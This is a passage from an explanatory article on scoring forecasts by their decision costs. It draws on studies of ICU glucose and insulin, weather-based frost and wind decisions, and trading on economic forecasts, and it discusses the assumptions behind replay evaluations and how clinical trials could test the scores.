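On this scale, forecasting 60 when glucose is 40 gives about 23 times the squared error of forecasting 240 when it is 260. Kovatchev's risk scale gives a factor of 24. But the logarithm also makes confusing 80 with 120 count about as much as confusing 40 with 65, although the estimated cost differs by 9 between the first pair and by 900 between the second. Someone who wants to minimize expected cost therefore needs to score forecasts with the costs directly.

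To compare treatments, Hripcsak and Albers applied the unit's insulin guideline twice for each run, once with the measured values and once with the forecasts. For example, the guideline starts insulin at 2 units an hour if the first value is 220, and lowers the rate to 1 if the next is 190. They recorded the largest difference between the two insulin rates at any time in the patient's record.

They found that the Parkes scores tracked RMSE fairly well, but the differences in treatment tracked neither well. Their published results for the 29 runs give these correlations:

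| | Average Parkes zone | Largest difference in insulin rate |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| RMSE on the cost scale | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Average Parkes zone | – | 0.35 |

The two clinical scores agree closely with each other but are no better than plain RMSE at predicting differences in insulin. This is not very surprising, because the guideline recommends insulin for high glucose, where large errors tend to dominate RMSE, while the cost scale gives more weight to lows. With only nine patients, the gap between 0.53 and 0.35 could also easily be due to chance.

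Patient 6 shows how far the measures can disagree. For the Parkes average, zone A counts as 0 and zone B as 1.

| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Average Parkes zone | Largest difference in insulin rate (units an hour) | Different decision about notifying a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 25 | 0.12 | 2 | Yes |
| Meal model | 25 | 0.13 | 2 | Yes |
| Long ultradian model | 33 | 0.20 | 4 | No |
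| Short ultradian model | 54 | 0.60 | 2 | No |

The ultradian models reproduce the natural rise and fall of glucose over 100 to 150 minutes. The run with an RMSE of 33 changed the insulin rate by up to 4 units an hour, while the run with an RMSE of 54 changed it by only 2. Only the two runs with the smallest errors changed whether the guideline called for a physician.

The correlations across all runs also partly reflect differences between patients, because some are harder to forecast than others. Choosing a model requires comparing runs for the same patient. For three patients, every model had the same largest difference in insulin. Five others had more than one run, and the largest difference varied between runs. For three of those five, neither the run with the lowest RMSE nor the run with the best Parkes average had the smallest difference. Choosing by either score added at most 1 unit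 an hour to the difference, so these choices may not have mattered much.

Hripcsak and Albers were cautious about their results. The 29 runs are not independent, because up to four of them use the same patient's measurements, and the study didn't measure any effect on patients. The insulin measure is also crude. It records only the largest difference, not its duration or the harm it would have caused, so one bad forecast can determine the result for a whole stay. The study is good evidence that a clinical score can fail to track treatment, but it can't show which score tracks treatment best.

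They suggest reporting RMSE on the cost scale, the error in peak glucose and the difference in insulin together. These three measures may explain most of the variation between runs, but that is a different goal from predicting harm.

### Expected and incurred costs

In their weather study, Raeth and Ludwig checked not only what each model's forecasts would have cost users but also whether the forecasts had led users to expect that cost. They call the difference the cost gap:

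cost gap = |expected cost of the chosen action − incurred cost|

In the earlier example, eating sugar has a loss of 1 and an untreated low has a loss of 10. If a model predicts a 1% chance of a low on evenings when the real chance is 5%, the person does nothing and expects a loss of 0.1, but the average loss is 0.5, which is 0.4 higher. A model that predicts 5% leads to the same decision, but the expected loss is correct. A forecast has decision calibration if the expected losses match the losses incurred on average. This matters to anyone who has to plan for the losses, such as a farmer deciding how much crop insurance to buy.

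The study compared a physics-based model with an AI model on decisions about frost, heat and wind power. For frost and heat, the user either protects or doesn't. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which the full damage occurs, from −4 to 4 °C for frost and from 30 to 38 °C for heat, as well as the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. For wind power, the operator promises one of ten amounts of power or switches off, and pays a penalty for delivering too little. The table shows the results for the AI model relative to the physics-based one:

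| Decision | Days ahead | Cost gap | Incurred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, hardy crops | 15 | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Frost, sensitive crops | 15 | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high danger temperatures | 10 | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | 1 to 15 | Small differences in both directions | Slightly lower |

Rankings for heat also varied by region, with the AI model doing better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. A simple warm or cold bias is unlikely to explain the frost results, because the differences remained when misses and false alarms were weighted equally.

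The incurred costs are more trustworthy than the cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig calculated a gap for each forecast and averaged the gaps so that errors in opposite directions wouldn't cancel, but this method rewards overconfidence. In the sugar example, an honest forecast of 5% has a gap of 0.5 on evenings without a low and 9.5 on evenings with one, for an average of 0.95. A forecast of 0% leads to the same decision but has an average gap of only 0.5. The AI model's temperature ensembles were too narrow, so some of its advantage in cost gap could come from overconfidence. The incurred cost doesn't have this problem because it is a proper score.

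A small gap can also come from avoiding risk. When the penalties for underdelivery rose, the gaps for wind power shrank at long lead times because the best action was often to switch off. Switching off has a fixed cost, so its gap is always zero.

### Error size and profit

Economists had found similar disagreements decades earlier. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why profit-maximizing firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model's errors are often about as small. They calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of US Treasury bill rates and found that these profits were only very weakly related to the usual measures of error.

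Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report that the correlation between RMSE and profit was not significant and often had the wrong sign, with larger errors going with larger profits. Profit was significantly correlated with how often a forecast got the direction right.

For example, suppose a price moves up or down by 1 each day, and a forecaster gets the direction right 55% of the time. A trader who follows the direction earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 a day on average. If the forecasts are always +1 or −1, their MSE is 0.45 × 2² = 1.8, much worse than the 1.0 for predicting no change. If the forecaster shrinks them to +0.1 and −0.1, the MSE falls to 0.99. The trader makes the same trades and the same profit in both cases.

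Even with ideal scaling, a useful ability to predict direction barely reduces squared error. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R^2 and Directional Accuracy*, derives the general relationship for forecasts that minimize MSE. If p is the chance of getting the direction right, the MSE skill score relative to predicting no change is

skill score = κ × (2p − 1)²

where κ depends on how much the sizes of the price changes vary. It was about 0.55 for the S&P 500 stock index, so forecasts that are right 55% of the time lower the MSE by only about 0.55%. The formula assumes that the forecaster is no more likely to be right on days with large moves.

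Later studies mostly find a weak link between forecast error and profit. *Heterogeneous Expectations and Tests of Efficiency* (Elliott and Ito, 1998) examined forecasts of the yen-dollar exchange rate that 42 companies made every two weeks from 1985 to 1996. In simulated trades, each company bought dollars for future delivery if its forecast was above the market price for that delivery, and sold them otherwise. Predicting no change in the exchange rate gave a lower squared error than nearly all the companies' forecasts. Yet trading on that prediction earned more than only two of the companies when forecasting one and three months ahead, and less than all of them at six months. The companies' profits were small and highly variable, though, and none was statistically significant at six months.

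Dorfman and McIntosh tested how much profit a trader would give up by choosing forecasts by MSE. They used three sources of hog price forecasts: an economic model, a time-series model and a pair of experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, their simulated trader followed whichever source had done best over the past year. Choosing by MSE earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing by past profit earned $669. A measure that also subtracted a penalty for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty. But with 64 quarters and a standard deviation of at least $2,000, each average has a standard error of about $250 or more, so the advantage of choosing by profit could be due to chance.

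*Do return prediction models add economic value?* (Cenesizoglu and Timmermann, 2012) found a generally positive but weak correlation between accuracy and economic value across a large set of stock-return models. Models often improved investment decisions despite having a higher MSE than a constant forecast. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found that the relationship depends on the market. In the data from EPEX, a European power exchange, improvements in RMSE appeared uncorrelated with improvements in profit per trade.

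Directional accuracy isn't a safe replacement for MSE, because getting the direction right matters more on days with large moves. The value of the same accuracy also differs between markets. In Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations, for traders with very little aversion to risk, forecasts that were right 55% of the time were worth about −$1,700 to a corn trader in 1988 but about $6,400 to a soybean trader.

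The rule that turns forecasts into actions can also undo an improvement in the forecasts. In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) set the accuracy of return forecasts exactly by mixing a small share of the actual future return into a historical average. With simple rules for when to hold US stocks, more accurate forecasts steadily raised the return relative to its risk. With a standard method for dividing money among many industries, the ratio rose at first, then fell or fluctuated, because the more varied forecasts led the method to choose extreme investments. The method treated the forecasts as more reliable than they were, and an insulin guideline could do the same. A poor result in a replay may therefore come from the decision rule rather than the forecasts.

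### What a replay assumes

All these replays assume that people follow the forecast. Suppose one glucose alarm catches nine lows out of ten but often sounds needlessly, and another catches seven with few false alarms. The first ranks higher in a replay. But if people respond to 60% of the first system's alarms and 90% of the second's, they treat 5.4 of every ten lows with the first and 6.3 with the second. The scorer can repeat the replay with different response rates, but needs data on real users to know which rates are realistic.

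A replay based on a guideline also assumes that the guideline is right. If the guideline recommends too much insulin, a forecast that leads to a safer dose counts as an error. Hripcsak and Albers note that insulin protocols differ between hospitals and could lead to different results, so a scorer should try more than one protocol.

Expert judgment is an alternative to relying on one written rule. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, two senior endocrinologists recommended hourly insulin doses after seeing each patient's full record, including what happened later. The model's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.9 units in one dataset and 1.9 in another, compared with 2.0 and 2.2 for the treating clinicians' doses. This comparison still measures agreement with experts, not benefit to patients. The endocrinologists' hindsight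 may also have led them to recommend doses that nobody could have justified at the time.

The third assumption is that acting does not change the outcome used for scoring. This is safe for frost, since covering a crop doesn't warm the night, and reasonable for a trader too small to move the market. It fails for glucose, because the values recorded in the intensive care study reflect the insulin that patients actually received. If the guideline had started insulin at 4 units an hour instead of 2, the next value might have been 150 instead of 190, but the replay continues with 190. The simulated doses can therefore drift away from those the guideline would have produced at the bedside. A simulator avoids this by recalculating glucose after each dose, as in the earlier test of insulin plans, but its results depend on how well it represents real patients.

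### Testing with real users

Researchers could check the first assumption inexpensively and without risk to patients by showing clinicians recorded cases with forecasts from randomly chosen models and asking what they would do. The answers would show whether clinicians act on the forecasts and whether the better-scoring model leads to better choices, though clinicians may act differently when treating a patient.

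Only a trial can show whether patients do better, and Hripcsak and Albers considered one far beyond the scope of their study. If glucose falls below 54 mg/dL on 5% of nights and a better forecast would reduce this to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 nights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few people had most of the lows.

A trial that compares a forecasting system with usual care shows whether the system helps, but provides little evidence about the score that researchers used to select it. To test the score, a trial has to compare models that the new score and RMSE rank differently. If patients do better with the model that the new score ranks higher, that supports using the score for similar patients and decisions. But one such comparison can't establish that the weights are right, because many other sets of weights would have ranked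 the same model higher.
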